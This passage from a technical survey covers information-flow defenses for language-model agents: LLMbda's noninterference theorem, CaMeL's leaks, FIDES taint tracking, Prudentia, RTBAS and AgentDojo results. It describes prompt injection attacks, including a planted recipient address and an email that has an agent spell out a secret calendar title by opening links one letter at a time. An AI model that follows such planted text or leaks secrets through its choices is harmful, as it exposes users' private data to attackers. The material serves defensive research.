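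Termination remains a gap here too. A proof that covers only runs that end doesn't apply if the first copy loops forever, because execution never reaches the assertion.

### When the list depends on the state

So far R has been a fixed set, but useful lists of permitted reads often depend on the data. For example, "the messages in Ben's thread" refers to different messages as the thread grows. Banerjee and colleagues found that such lists can make the two-run definition fail when one command follows another.

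Their example needs a set of objects, here a set called shared that contains calendar entries, and a field that each entry has, here its hour. The reads clause lists the hour of every entry in shared. Consider two starting states with entries p and q:

| | shared | p's hour | q's hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| State s | {p} | 3 | 4 |
| State t | {p, q} | 3 | 5 |

In state s, the clause covers only p's hour, on which the two states agree, so s agrees with t. In state t, it covers both hours, and the states disagree about q, so t does not agree with s.

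The first command, tidy, moves an entry from 3 to 6 if shared consists of that entry and one at 5. (Its precondition is that shared has one or two entries and any entry at 3 and any entry at 5 together make up shared.) From s it does nothing, and from t it moves p to 6. Tidy passes the test on these states. With s first, the run writes nothing, so there is nothing to compare. With t first, the starting states do not agree, so the condition does not apply.

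A second command sets a flag to −1 if p's hour is 3 and to 1 otherwise. Its clause lists p's hour, and the command also passes. But running tidy and then this command violates the two clauses combined, because s and t agree on everything the clauses list, yet the flag ends as −1 from s and as 1 from t.

The remedy is to require framed reads, which means that a clause listing the hours of the entries in shared must also list shared itself. The states s and t then disagree on a listed location, agreement works the same way in both directions, and the proof rule for sequences becomes sound. Banerjee and colleagues make an exception for objects that the first command creates, because a clause for the whole sequence cannot sensibly refer to the fields of an object that does not exist at the start.

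This problem is likely to come up in reads clauses for agents, because permissions such as "events that Ben is invited to" have the same form. Knowing which events those are reveals information about the guest lists, so the clause should include the guest lists too.

### Dependence contracts in SPARK and ACSL

Banerjee and colleagues' reads clauses apply to a whole command, so anything the command writes may depend on anything it may read. Suppose Ana also wants the agent to note in a private file how long she will need to travel from the hospital. That note depends on the titles, so R must now include them, and the clause no longer prevents the email to Ben from depending on them too.

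Some contract languages for ordinary code avoid this by stating dependence separately for each output. SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for verification, has a Depends contract for the purpose. Ana's task could look like this:

```
procedure Answer_Ben
  with Global  => (Input  => (Email, Busy, Titles),
                   In_Out => (Outbox, Notes)),
       Depends => (Outbox =>+ (Email, Busy),
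                   Notes  =>+ (Busy, Titles));
```

The Global part lists the five variables the procedure may read, and marks two of them as ones it may also change. The Depends part lists the sources of each output, and the plus sign adds the output's own earlier value as a source. Titles may influence the notes but not the outbox. Busy and Titles have to be separate variables because these contracts refer to whole variables, not single fields.

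SPARK's flow analysis compares the contract with the code, and it counts dependences that arise through conditions as well as through copying. If the code used a title to choose between the office and the phone, the tool would report that Outbox depends on Titles. Like Denning and Denning's compiler, it can also report a dependence that has no effect, for example when both branches of an "if" assign the same value.

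ACSL, a specification language for C, puts the same information into its version of the modifies clause:

```
/*@ assigns outbox \from outbox, email, busy[0..15];
    assigns notes  \from notes, busy[0..15], titles[0..15];
*/
void answer_ben(void);
```

Without the "from" parts, this just lists the locations that the function may change. Each "from" adds the locations that the new value may depend on. Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs, also lets the author mark a source as "indirect" if it affects only conditions or addresses. This roughly separates implicit flows from explicit ones.

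Both notations treat dependence as all or nothing, so they fail on Ana's "HOLD" titles, as a plain reads clause does. Once the contract lists Titles as a source for the outbox, it also permits the agent to send Ben the titles themselves. To rule that out, Ana would have to specify which facts about the titles the agent may release.

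## Proving noninterference for a whole language-model agent

Self-composition and the contracts of SPARK and ACSL all start from the program's text, but Ana's agent has no complete text. A language model picks its next action, and nobody can read the model's weights as code. Some agents also run a new program that the model writes for each request. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove noninterference for such agents in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They treat the model as a black box that returns random replies, and they label all its inputs and outputs.

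LLMbda is a lambda calculus, a very small programming language built mostly from functions, with added operations for calling a model. A developer writes the whole agent in it, including the loop, the tools and the rules for outgoing messages. The labels can come from any lattice. In the simplest one, a label is a set that may contain U, for untrusted, and S, for secret, so data labeled {} is trusted and public. The join of two labels is their union. The notation l ⊑ m means that data labeled l may flow to a place labeled m, which here requires m to contain everything in l.

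Ana would label the titles in her calendar {S}. She would leave the free-or-busy marks at {} because she has decided that Ben may learn them. To enforce this, send_email can use an instruction called assert, which stops the program if a value's label does not flow to a given label. If send_email asserts that the text of every message flows to {U}, the program stops before sending any text whose label contains S.

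### Four operations on a conversation

In LLMbda, the conversation with the model is a list of messages, with one label for the whole list. Four operations act on the list.

| Operation | Effect on the messages | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| send | adds a message | joins the message's label to it |
| receive | adds the model's reply and runs the reply as code | the code runs under the conversation's label |
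| fork | runs part of the program, then restores the earlier messages | restores the earlier label |
| clear | removes all messages | resets it to the label of the current step |

The conversation's label is a context label, the join of the labels of everything the model has been shown. Any of those messages may have influenced the reply, so the reply cannot have a lower label. In LLMbda, a plain answer such as a number also counts as code, since it is a program that returns itself.

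With fork and clear, a developer can build a quarantined model in a few lines. The program forks, clears the conversation, shows the model Ben's email and asks which day he mentions. When the fork ends, the main conversation returns to its earlier state, so the planning model has not seen the email and its conversation keeps the label {}. The answer leaves the fork labeled {U} because Ben's email is untrusted.

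### The program-counter label

Labels on values track explicit flows but miss implicit ones, such as when a program uses a title to choose between two fixed replies. LLMbda therefore also labels the current step of the program. This program-counter label, written pc, records which data the program used to decide to take that step.

At the start, pc is {}. When the program tests a title and enters a branch, pc becomes {S} inside the branch, and everything the branch computes gets at least that label. If the program chooses between "Let's talk by phone" and "Your office is fine" by testing a title, either message is therefore labeled secret, and send_email will not send it. After the branch, pc returns to its earlier value.

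Code the model writes follows the same rule, because LLMbda runs each reply with the conversation's label as pc. If the model has read a secret title, its code runs as secret code, and nothing the code computes can get a public label. This holds even if an attacker fully controls the model.

### When a secret decides whether to send a prompt

Garby and colleagues give a short example of an implicit flow through the conversation itself. Here it is with one of Ana's titles as the secret, where "ask" means send and then receive:

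```
ask "Remember this value: x = false";
if title = "Hospital visit" then ask "Set x = true";
ask "Give me the value of x"
```

After the first line, the conversation has the label {}. If the title is "Hospital visit", the program enters the branch and pc becomes {S}. Before the program sends anything, LLMbda checks that pc flows to the conversation's label. {S} does not flow to {}, so the program stops with an error.

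Letting the message through and raising the conversation's label to {S} would protect this run, because the model's last answer, "true", would then be secret, but it would leak information when the program skips the branch. If the title is "Lunch", the program does skip it, the conversation keeps the label {}, and the model answers "false" with a public label. Anyone who sees that answer learns that Ana has no hospital visit at 14:00. Fenton's program has the same flaw, with a variable in place of the conversation. Denning's remedy was to have the compiler find what a skipped branch could have changed, but in an agent the skipped branch may contain code that the model has not written yet. In LLMbda, a step with a secret pc instead cannot change a public conversation at all, a rule that Garby and colleagues take from earlier work by Austin and Flanagan.

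A developer who needs such a program can send the model something secret before the test. The conversation then has the label {S} whichever way the test goes, so LLMbda allows the branch. The final answer is secret in both cases, so send_email will not send it to Ben.

Stopping the program still reveals one bit, because the original version stops if the title is "Hospital visit" and finishes if it is "Lunch".

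### The theorem

The main theorem has to allow for this one-bit leak and for a model that can answer the same prompt in different ways. It concerns an observer cleared for some label m, who sees every value whose label flows to m. Write C for a conversation and e for a program. Two starting points look alike to the observer, written ~ₘ, if they differ only in parts whose labels do not flow to m. For each starting point, let

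⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ₘ

be the probability of each final outcome, where outcomes that look alike to the observer count as one. These probabilities can add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability that the program loops forever or gets stuck at a failed check.

If every run finished, the two lists of probabilities would have to be equal. Garby and colleagues ask for something weaker. They call two lists μ and ν compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if there is a third list ω that adds up to at most 1 and is at least as large as both μ and ν for every outcome. Their theorem, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, is that for every m,

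if C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁, then ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ.

If two starting points differ only in secrets, letting more runs finish could by itself make each outcome the observer sees equally likely from both.

For example, an agent might pick one of two replies at random without looking at the titles. If it picked the phone and the title is "Hospital visit", it loops forever.

| | Title is "Hospital visit" | Title is "Lunch" | Larger of the two |
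|---|---|---|---|
| "Your office is fine." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Let's talk by phone." | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never finishes | 0.5 | 0 | (not an outcome) |

The larger values add up to 1, so they can serve as ω, which makes the two lists compatible. An agent that always suggests the phone before a hospital visit and the office before a lunch fails the test, because its larger values add up to 2. No LLMbda program can behave like that and still give its reply a public label.

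Garby and colleagues first tried a definition that compared probabilities only among runs that finish, but rejected it. One problem with it is that, for the agent in the table, the office reply has probability 1 among finished runs with one title and 0.5 with the other, even though the title affects only whether the agent finishes.

Compatibility also limits how far apart the two lists can be. Define their distance as Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|, where q ranges over the outcomes, and let div(μ) be the probability of not finishing. Then

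Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

The bound follows from summing |μ(q) − ν(q)| over all outcomes. Each difference is twice the larger value minus the sum of both. The larger values add up to at most 1, since ω is at least as large as each of them. The values of μ add up to 1 − div(μ), and those of ν add up to 1 − div(ν). The differences therefore add up to at most div(μ) + div(ν), and halving this sum gives the bound. For the agent in the table, both sides of the bound equal 0.25. If the agent always finishes, both sides are 0 and the secret has no effect on what the observer sees.

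The distance leaves out what Ben can learn from getting no reply at all.

### Skipping the secret parts

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues must find a suitable ω for every program and every pair of starting points. They get ω from a second way of running programs, the skipping semantics, which follows the ordinary rules until it reaches a label that does not flow to m. It then skips that part of the computation and continues with an empty placeholder.

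Skipping can only make a visible outcome more likely, because the skipped part might have looped or failed. It also gives the same result for both starting points, because it never uses the secrets in which they differ. Write μ₀ and μ₁ for the ordinary probabilities and ω₀ and ω₁ for those under skipping. Then

μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁.

The skipping probabilities add up to at most 1, so they are the ω the theorem requires. In the example with the random replies, the skipping semantics skips the test on the title and finishes with each reply half the time, which matches the last column of the table.

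Smith and Alpízar had made a similar argument for a simple language with random choices by deleting the secret commands from the program's text. That does not work for an agent whose model writes code during the run, so Garby and colleagues skip the secret commands as the program runs.

### What the Lean proof covers

The proofs and the LLMbda interpreter are both written in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, so the theorems are about the same program that runs the agent. A further theorem shows that running the interpreter on randomly drawn model replies produces each outcome with the probability that the semantics gives it. The noninterference theorem covers every LLMbda program and makes no assumption about how the model behaves or what code it returns. It still holds when a program uses the endorse operation to treat chosen untrusted data as trusted, because a separate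 theorem shows that endorsing cannot release secrets.

The proof takes the labels as given. If Ana's calendar tool returns titles with the label {}, LLMbda will let the agent send them to Ben and the theorem will still hold. Someone has to label the data correctly where it enters and put checks on every tool that sends data out. That is much less code to review than a whole agent, but the proof does not cover it.

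The probabilities match a real model only if the conversation so far fixes the odds of each reply and each reply is drawn independently of other calls. A service that carried information from one conversation into another would break this assumption. The proof also does not cover the network call to the model.

The theorem compares the final results of runs and treats all the tools and data sources as part of the program. For example, the user's bank account in the experiments is a record that the tools read and update. Like Banerjee and colleagues' condition, the theorem does not cover a real email sent before a run gets stuck. The semantics also does not model time, so a reply that takes longer when a title is sensitive does not count as a leak. A prompt that contains a secret does not count as a leak either, although the model's provider receives it.

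### CaMeL and its gaps

CaMeL, a widely cited system from Google DeepMind, has similar aims. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) to repair a weakness in the Dual LLM pattern. Willison (2025) illustrates this weakness in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model never sees the notes, so text planted there cannot change the plan. But the quarantined model has to read the address from the notes, and planted text could make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the attacker.

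CaMeL's planning model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, which a custom interpreter runs. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their capabilities and allows or denies the call. Bob's address comes from the notes, so a policy can treat it as untrusted and require the user to approve the message before it is sent. Because the plan exists before any tool runs, Nikolaou and colleagues also check it in advance for certain faults, such as a path on which untrusted data could determine the recipient of a direct message.

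Garby and colleagues found two important gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. One arises when a secret decides whether a branch runs. If the branch doesn't run, CaMeL can leave a public label on something the branch would have changed, as in Fenton's program. LLMbda leaks at most one bit in this situation because it stops, but CaMeL continues, so a program can repeat the leak to reveal a long secret one bit at a time.

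The other gap is in the retry loop. When a plan fails, CaMeL gives the planning model the error message and asks for a new plan. This loop runs outside the tracked interpreter, so each new plan starts with clean labels even though the error may have depended on private or untrusted data. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce the risk, but has no proof that this is enough.

CaMeL's developers knew it had leaks of this general kind. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that they demonstrated two, one through indirect dependencies and one through exceptions, and concluded that the system "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks". Garby and colleagues also found simpler mistakes. For example, CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into longer text. They blame the lack of a formal definition, which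 leaves the Python code as the only statement of the rules. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's guarantee also does not hold when one protected agent hands work to another.

### The banking experiment

To test whether an agent can be useful under these restrictions, Garby and colleagues wrote one in LLMbda and ran it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo. Retries were the main difficulty. When a plan fails on real data, the error message can depend on that data, so the conversation's label rises and the next plan inherits it. Their agent, Randori, therefore tries its plans on made-up data first. In this practice mode, reading a file returns a placeholder and sending money does nothing. Once a plan works there, or the agent runs out of retries, the model writes a final version for the real account.

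The banking suite has 16 user tasks and 9 injected attacks, which make 144 pairs. With three repetitions, each model did 48 runs without an attack and 432 with one. The table shows GPT-5.2's results with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | 75% ± 18.9 | 65% ± 6.7 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% ± 23.4 | 71.1% ± 7.7 |
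| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 30% ± 8.1 |

The intervals in the first column are very wide because there are only 16 tasks, and even those for 75% and 37.5% overlap. Under attack, the LLMbda agent clearly leads CaMeL with its checks on. Some of that lead may come from the LLMbda agent's policies, which are a less strict subset of CaMeL's. CaMeL's percentages under attack also exclude some runs that did not finish.

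Attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. Both successes used GPT-5.2 and the same pair of task and attack. The user asks the agent to make a payment as a text file instructs, and the attacker replaces the file's contents. The payment passed the check because the agent had endorsed those contents. Labels cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, so they could stop this attack only by blocking every payment based on an untrusted file.

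This attack fails without endorsement, but so do legitimate tasks of the same kind. Three of the 16 tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it. When there were no attacks, removing endorsement lowered the completion rate from 75% to 62.5% for Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% for MiMo-v2.5.

The near-perfect security score is weaker evidence for labels than it looks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that never appears in a plan for the user's task, so writing the plan before reading untrusted data is generally enough to defeat it. For the other 47, GPT-5.2 resisted 139 of 141 attacks, with an interval from 90% to 99.8%. CaMeL with its policy checks off did about as well with GPT-5.2, resisting 239 of the 240 attacks in its completed runs. The attacks were too weak to show much benefit from enforcing labels. AgentDojo also does not score unprompted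 leaks, so the case for using LLMbda to keep the hospital visit out of Ana's reply rests on the theorem.

### A typed route

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) get similar guarantees without designing a new language. Their system, ELBA, uses Haskell, in which the type of a program limits the effects it can have. A program of type Int, for example, can compute a whole number but cannot read a file or send a message. The developer states the type the model's code must have, and ELBA checks the code before running it. If the check fails, the model gets the error and tries again. In *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach with Scala 3.

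To control information flow, ELBA requires the model's code to have a type from LIO, an existing Haskell library. The type check ensures that the code can reach the outside world only through LIO, which keeps a current label, raises it whenever the code reads something and blocks any write that would break the policy. Much like a fork in LLMbda, a function called toLabeled lets a sub-agent read untrusted text and return a sealed result without raising the main agent's label.

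Zhou and colleagues prove that any property that the host language's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The proof replaces each call with ordinary code that queries the model, checks the type of its answer and runs that answer. By "property" they mean a condition on the whole set of a program's traces, so the theorem can cover hyperproperties such as noninterference. The theorem guarantees no more than the language and library already do. It also treats the model as a fixed function, whereas LLMbda handles random replies.

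On AgentDojo's Slack suite, newer models resisted every standard attack even with policies off, so Zhou and colleagues also simulated attacks that always take over the sub-agent that reads the planted text. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded in 2,940 runs with policies on.

With no attack under way, ELBA completed 14 to 18 of the 21 Slack tasks with its protective policies off but only 8 to 10 with them on, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6 with its own policies on.

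## Taint tracking: stopping direct flows only

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft argue that once an agent has read anything secret, noninterference would forbid nearly every call an outsider can observe. After reading Ana's calendar, her agent could not answer Ben or even open a web page with directions to his office, because its choice to do so might depend on what it had read.

The FIDES system uses taint tracking, which attaches labels to data at run time and carries them to whatever the agent computes from that data. FIDES is designed to stop the agent from sending secret data to the wrong person, but not to stop that person from inferring secrets from the actions the agent chooses. TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, makes the same compromise, as do web browsers.

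### The tracked loop

In FIDES, the planner is ordinary code that decides after each message whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. Each tool f has a list R(f) of the parts of the datastore it may read and a list W(f) of the parts it may write. Every part x has a current label τ(x).

When the model asks for a tool call, the loop first checks the call against a policy. If the call passes, the loop runs the tool and computes the label

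ℓ = ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ ⨆ { τ(x) : x ∈ R(f) }.

Here ℓ_f is the label of the decision to call the tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the arguments. The tool's result and everything in W(f) get the label ℓ. A reply from the model gets the label of its whole prompt, as in LLMbda.

The loop uses the read footprint R(f) to determine how secret a tool's result might be, not to forbid reads as a reads clause does. Mistakes in R(f) are also more dangerous. Omitting the calendar from a reads clause only makes the task fail, but if a developer omits it from R(read_calendar), the titles come back labeled public and the loop lets them be sent out. The loop doesn't check the footprints, though a verifier could do so for any tool whose code is available.

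A list that is too long also causes trouble. If read_email declares that it may read the whole inbox, Ben's message comes back with the hospital letter's label as well as its own. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues wrapped the tools in code that labels individual fields of the output, so a subject line and a body can have different labels.

The outbox shows why R(f) has to cover dependence. send_email adds a message to the existing outbox, so the new contents depend on the old. If R(send_email) left out the outbox, the loop would relabel the entire outbox based on the new message alone, and older private messages could end up with a public label. Including the outbox prevents this, but then the tool's confirmation that the email was sent also gets the label of every old message.

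### Ana's reply, step by step

With the simplest planner, which puts every result into the conversation, Ana's task goes like this.

| Step | Label of the new item | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | (everyone, trusted) | (everyone, trusted) |
| read_email returns Ben's message | ({Ana, Ben}, untrusted) | ({Ana, Ben}, untrusted) |
| read_calendar returns Tuesday | ({Ana}, untrusted) | ({Ana}, untrusted) |
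| The model asks to email Ben | ({Ana}, untrusted) | The loop refuses the call |

The calendar is labeled untrusted even though Ana wrote every entry herself. The model had read Ben's message before fetching the calendar, so text planted in the message could have influenced the decision to fetch it, and the formula for ℓ includes the label of that decision.

The loop would now refuse any email to Ben, even "Thanks, Ben, I'll get back to you", because the model would write it in the same context. Context labels never become less restrictive as a conversation grows, so in a long session the loop can end up blocking almost every action, a problem called label creep. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *RTBAS* that this is an old problem in information flow control and that agents make it worse, because anything in a model's history could in theory influence its next tool call.

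### Two rules for tool calls

FIDES can enforce many policies, but Costa and colleagues concentrate on two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. The permitted-readers rule allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

The permitted-readers rule limits what a message can contain, but a planted instruction can still make the agent send one. The trusted-action rule stops the planted instruction, but lets the agent send Ana's private data anywhere if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. Costa and colleagues say that requiring both rules gives strong guarantees.

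Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, which continues the work on FIDES, require only one of the two for tools that send data out. The reasoning, which the first paper already gives, is that when a trusted context leads to a disclosure, one can assume that the user intended it. (Researchers call this robust declassification.)

That assumption is doubtful for Ana, because Goel and Gurevych's agents leaked in ordinary office tasks with no attacker. Suppose Ana tells her agent to send Ben her free times, and the model never sees Ben's email. Her request and her calendar are both trusted, so the trusted-action rule allows the email, including the sentence about the hospital. The agent can therefore send that sentence if the policy accepts either rule, but if it requires both, the loop blocks the email even when it contains only her free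 times.

### Hiding results in variables

FIDES slows label creep by keeping some tool results out of the conversation. If a result's label would make the context label more restrictive, the planner stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the model might see the date of an email but not its text. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and the planner then replaces the name with the contents, which keep their original label.

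This refines the Dual LLM pattern, which hides all results, even harmless ones. FIDES also has a quarantined model that can answer questions about a variable. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the context label and the labels of the variables the model used.

For Ana, the agent could store Ben's message and her calendar in variables, have the quarantined model write the reply, and then ask to send it. Because the data stays hidden in variables, the context label stays at (everyone, trusted), and the agent can still send other emails afterwards, which it could not do in the table. But the reply still has a label that allows only Ana to read it, because it comes from her calendar.

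### Tasks whose plan depends on the data

Hiding works only if the model can plan without seeing what is hidden. Costa and colleagues define this formally. Let D be the set of possible starting datastores for a task t, and let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of sequences of tool calls and final responses that solve the task from datastore d. The task is data-independent if

⋂ { ⟦t⟧(d) : d ∈ D } ≠ ∅,

which means that a single sequence works for every possible datastore. Otherwise the task is data-dependent.

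The task "Summarize my top three emails and send the summary to a colleague" is data-independent if the agent can use variables in place of the emails' contents. The agent reads the emails into one variable, has the quarantined model write a summary into a second, and sends the summary. These steps are the same whatever the emails contain. A malicious email can still ruin the summary, for example with an instruction to leave it empty, but it cannot add a tool call.

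The task "If one of my top three emails asks for a meeting, create the event" is data-dependent because whether the agent should create an event depends on what the emails say. To find out, the planning model can open the variable containing the emails, which exposes it to everything in them and makes the context untrusted. It can also ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer and read only that. The answer is still untrusted, so the policy has to make an exception for values too small to carry an instruction.

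Data-dependent tasks are also the ones that need implicit flows, because the agent's choice of action has to depend on what it read. If the data is secret and an outsider can observe the action, noninterference forbids the task.

### Explicit secrecy

The guarantee that FIDES offers for secrets is called explicit secrecy. The first version of the paper defines it by replaying a run. Take any run, complete or partial, that starts from a datastore d₁. Let g be the function that applies the run's tool calls, with the same arguments, to any datastore it is given. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if the two datastores agree on everything public. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such run and every d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂,

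g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

Noninterference would restart the agent on d₂, where it might choose different calls. Explicit secrecy repeats the calls from d₁, so it does not detect differences in what the agent chooses to do. The definition also assumes a deterministic model and leaves out timing and network packet size.

The definition permits the following leak. Ben invites Ana to his office and includes a link to directions on his own website. The agent checks her calendar and opens the link only if she has no hospital visit that day. Ben's website log shows whether anyone opened it. If the agent opens the link, the run adds one visit to the log, and replaying that run on a calendar with a hospital visit adds the same visit. If the agent doesn't open the link, the run adds nothing to the log on either calendar. Both runs satisfy the definition, but Ben still learns one bit about Ana's health.

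The two rules do not stop this either. The permitted-readers rule checks the label of the argument, a web address that Ben wrote and may read, but not the label of the decision to open it.

Taken literally, this definition is even weaker than the loop. Because g keeps the arguments fixed, the definition also accepts an email in which the model has written "I have a hospital visit at 14:00". Replaying that call on the calendar with the lunch sends Ben the same sentence, so g(d₁) and g(d₂) still match. Ana's protection against that sentence therefore comes from the permitted-readers check, which blocks it because of its label. The definition does reject a tool that copies titles into the outbox by itself.

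In the revised version of the FIDES paper, Costa and colleagues state a stronger guarantee for integrity (noninterference) than for confidentiality (explicit secrecy). Garby and colleagues also describe a noninterference theorem for FIDES, which holds for any set of tools but only for one fixed agent loop.

The difference arises because the trusted-action rule checks the label of the decision. If two runs differ only in untrusted text, the model makes the same decisions in both until it sees some of that text. After that, the rule blocks every consequential call in both runs. An attacker therefore cannot change which consequential actions the agent takes, even indirectly, unless the policy makes an exception, such as the one for yes-or-no answers.

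### How much can leak through choices

In ordinary code, leaks of this kind are often slow because they depend on branches that a programmer happened to write. A language model can follow branches that an attacker writes in plain English, so it can leak much more than a single bit. Suppose Ben's email contains 26 links, one for each letter, and asks the assistant to spell out the title of the 14:00 entry by opening the matching links in order. If the model reads this request and the links stay in variables with Ben's label, the permitted-readers rule allows every visit, and the assistant can spell "hospital visit", without the space, in 13 visits.

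Garby and colleagues object to such relaxations mainly because they are hard to audit. FIDES deliberately does not track secrets through choices, and it can let small values such as yes-or-no answers through a policy. They write that each decision is defensible, but that nobody looking at a particular run can tell an intended release from a leak. They also criticize CaMeL's retry loop because an attacker can repeat a one-bit leak, and that criticism applies here too.

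A developer could close the gap by having the permitted-readers rule also check the label of the decision. The rule would then block Ben's 26 links. Once the calendar had influenced the context, it would also stop the agent from opening the one link to his directions, or any other outside page. Costa and colleagues consider this restriction unusable. Whether they are right depends on how many tasks an agent can still complete, and their experiments show that even the looser rules reduce that number considerably.

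### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have since replaced. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targets it. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. The basic planner puts every result into the conversation.

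| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, policies off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic planner, policies on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policies off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, policies on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four suites, turning the policies on cuts the basic planner's score from 84% to 42% and FIDES's from 61% to 50%. FIDES loses less because its variables keep untrusted text out of the context. Most of the gap between FIDES and the unprotected basic planner exists even with the policies off. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have.

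A better model reduces that loss. With o1 and policies off, FIDES was only 6.3 percentage points behind the basic planner. With policies on, it was 16 points ahead, up from 8 with GPT-4o. It also completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Better models cannot complete every task under FIDES. Costa and colleagues classified about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as data-dependent, compared with 5% in the workspace suite. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which FIDES is supposed to block. The model completed a few tasks by luck. In one, it had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could not see the transaction's hidden description, so it guessed from the large amount and changed the password.

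The planted text in the attacks includes the names of the user's tools and instructions on which to call. With GPT-4o and policies off, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With policies on, none succeeded against either. Costa and colleagues excluded from these counts some attacks that AgentDojo scored as successes, such as those that changed the wording of a text without changing the agent's actions or revealing a secret.

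The results are better evidence about planted instructions than about Ana's problem, since AgentDojo does not score unprompted leaks, and in these tests FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, not because it was secret.

### Counting how often the agent has to ask

When a call is blocked, the application can ask the user to approve it instead of ending the task. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to systems like FIDES because they counted only what a protected agent could do without approvals. In practice, the unprotected agents would also need a person to confirm many of their actions. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, asks the user to approve any tool call that does more than read.

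They propose two measures. Let v(i) be the number of calls in run i that break the policy and so need approval. For n tasks with one run each, the completion rate with at most k approvals per task is

TCR@k = (1/n) · |{ i : run i completes its task and v(i) ≤ k }|.

The other measure, the human-in-the-loop load, is the sum of v(i) over the completed tasks. If the permitted-readers rule applies to Ana's plain reply and she has to approve it, the task fails under TCR@0 and succeeds under TCR@1.

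Even basic label tracking reduced the number of approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate. Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model the label of its context and the policy of each tool. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why and list its planned next calls. This helps it avoid opening untrusted text early in a task and having later calls blocked.

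Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. Suppose an email from outside lists ten tasks that each require a consequential call. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten tasks without asking again. But if the user has overlooked a planted instruction in the email, the trusted-action rule no longer stops the agent from following it.

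Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent for secrets. They argue that whether it is appropriate to release something private depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve each call separately. Ana would have to approve the reply to Ben even if she had approved a similar one to another supplier that morning.

Compared with FIDES, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without approvals and reduced the approval load by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, another prompt injection benchmark, but every WASP task is data-independent. Both measures assume no attack and a user who approves every call needed to finish the task. They measure how often the agent interrupts the user, not whether a tired user would notice a bad request.

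### Removing what the next step does not need

To reduce label creep, RTBAS instead uses a screener that decides which parts of the history are relevant to the agent's next step. The system removes the other parts from the prompt before that step, then labels the new reply or tool call with the join of the remaining parts' labels. The screener can be a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

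Because the system removes whatever the screener doesn't keep, a mistaken screener does limited damage. If it keeps a planted instruction, the next call is untrusted and the user has to confirm it. If it drops the instruction, the model never sees it. However, the screener reads everything, so its choice of what to keep can depend on a secret. This is another implicit flow, which the labels on the remaining text do not record.

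Zhong and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policies and lowered task completion under attack by less than 2%. They also built a benchmark for accidental leaks, which is closer to Ana's situation. On that benchmark, RTBAS protected confidential data as well as an ideal screener would, and in all but one task it ran the same calls without confirmation as that screener would.

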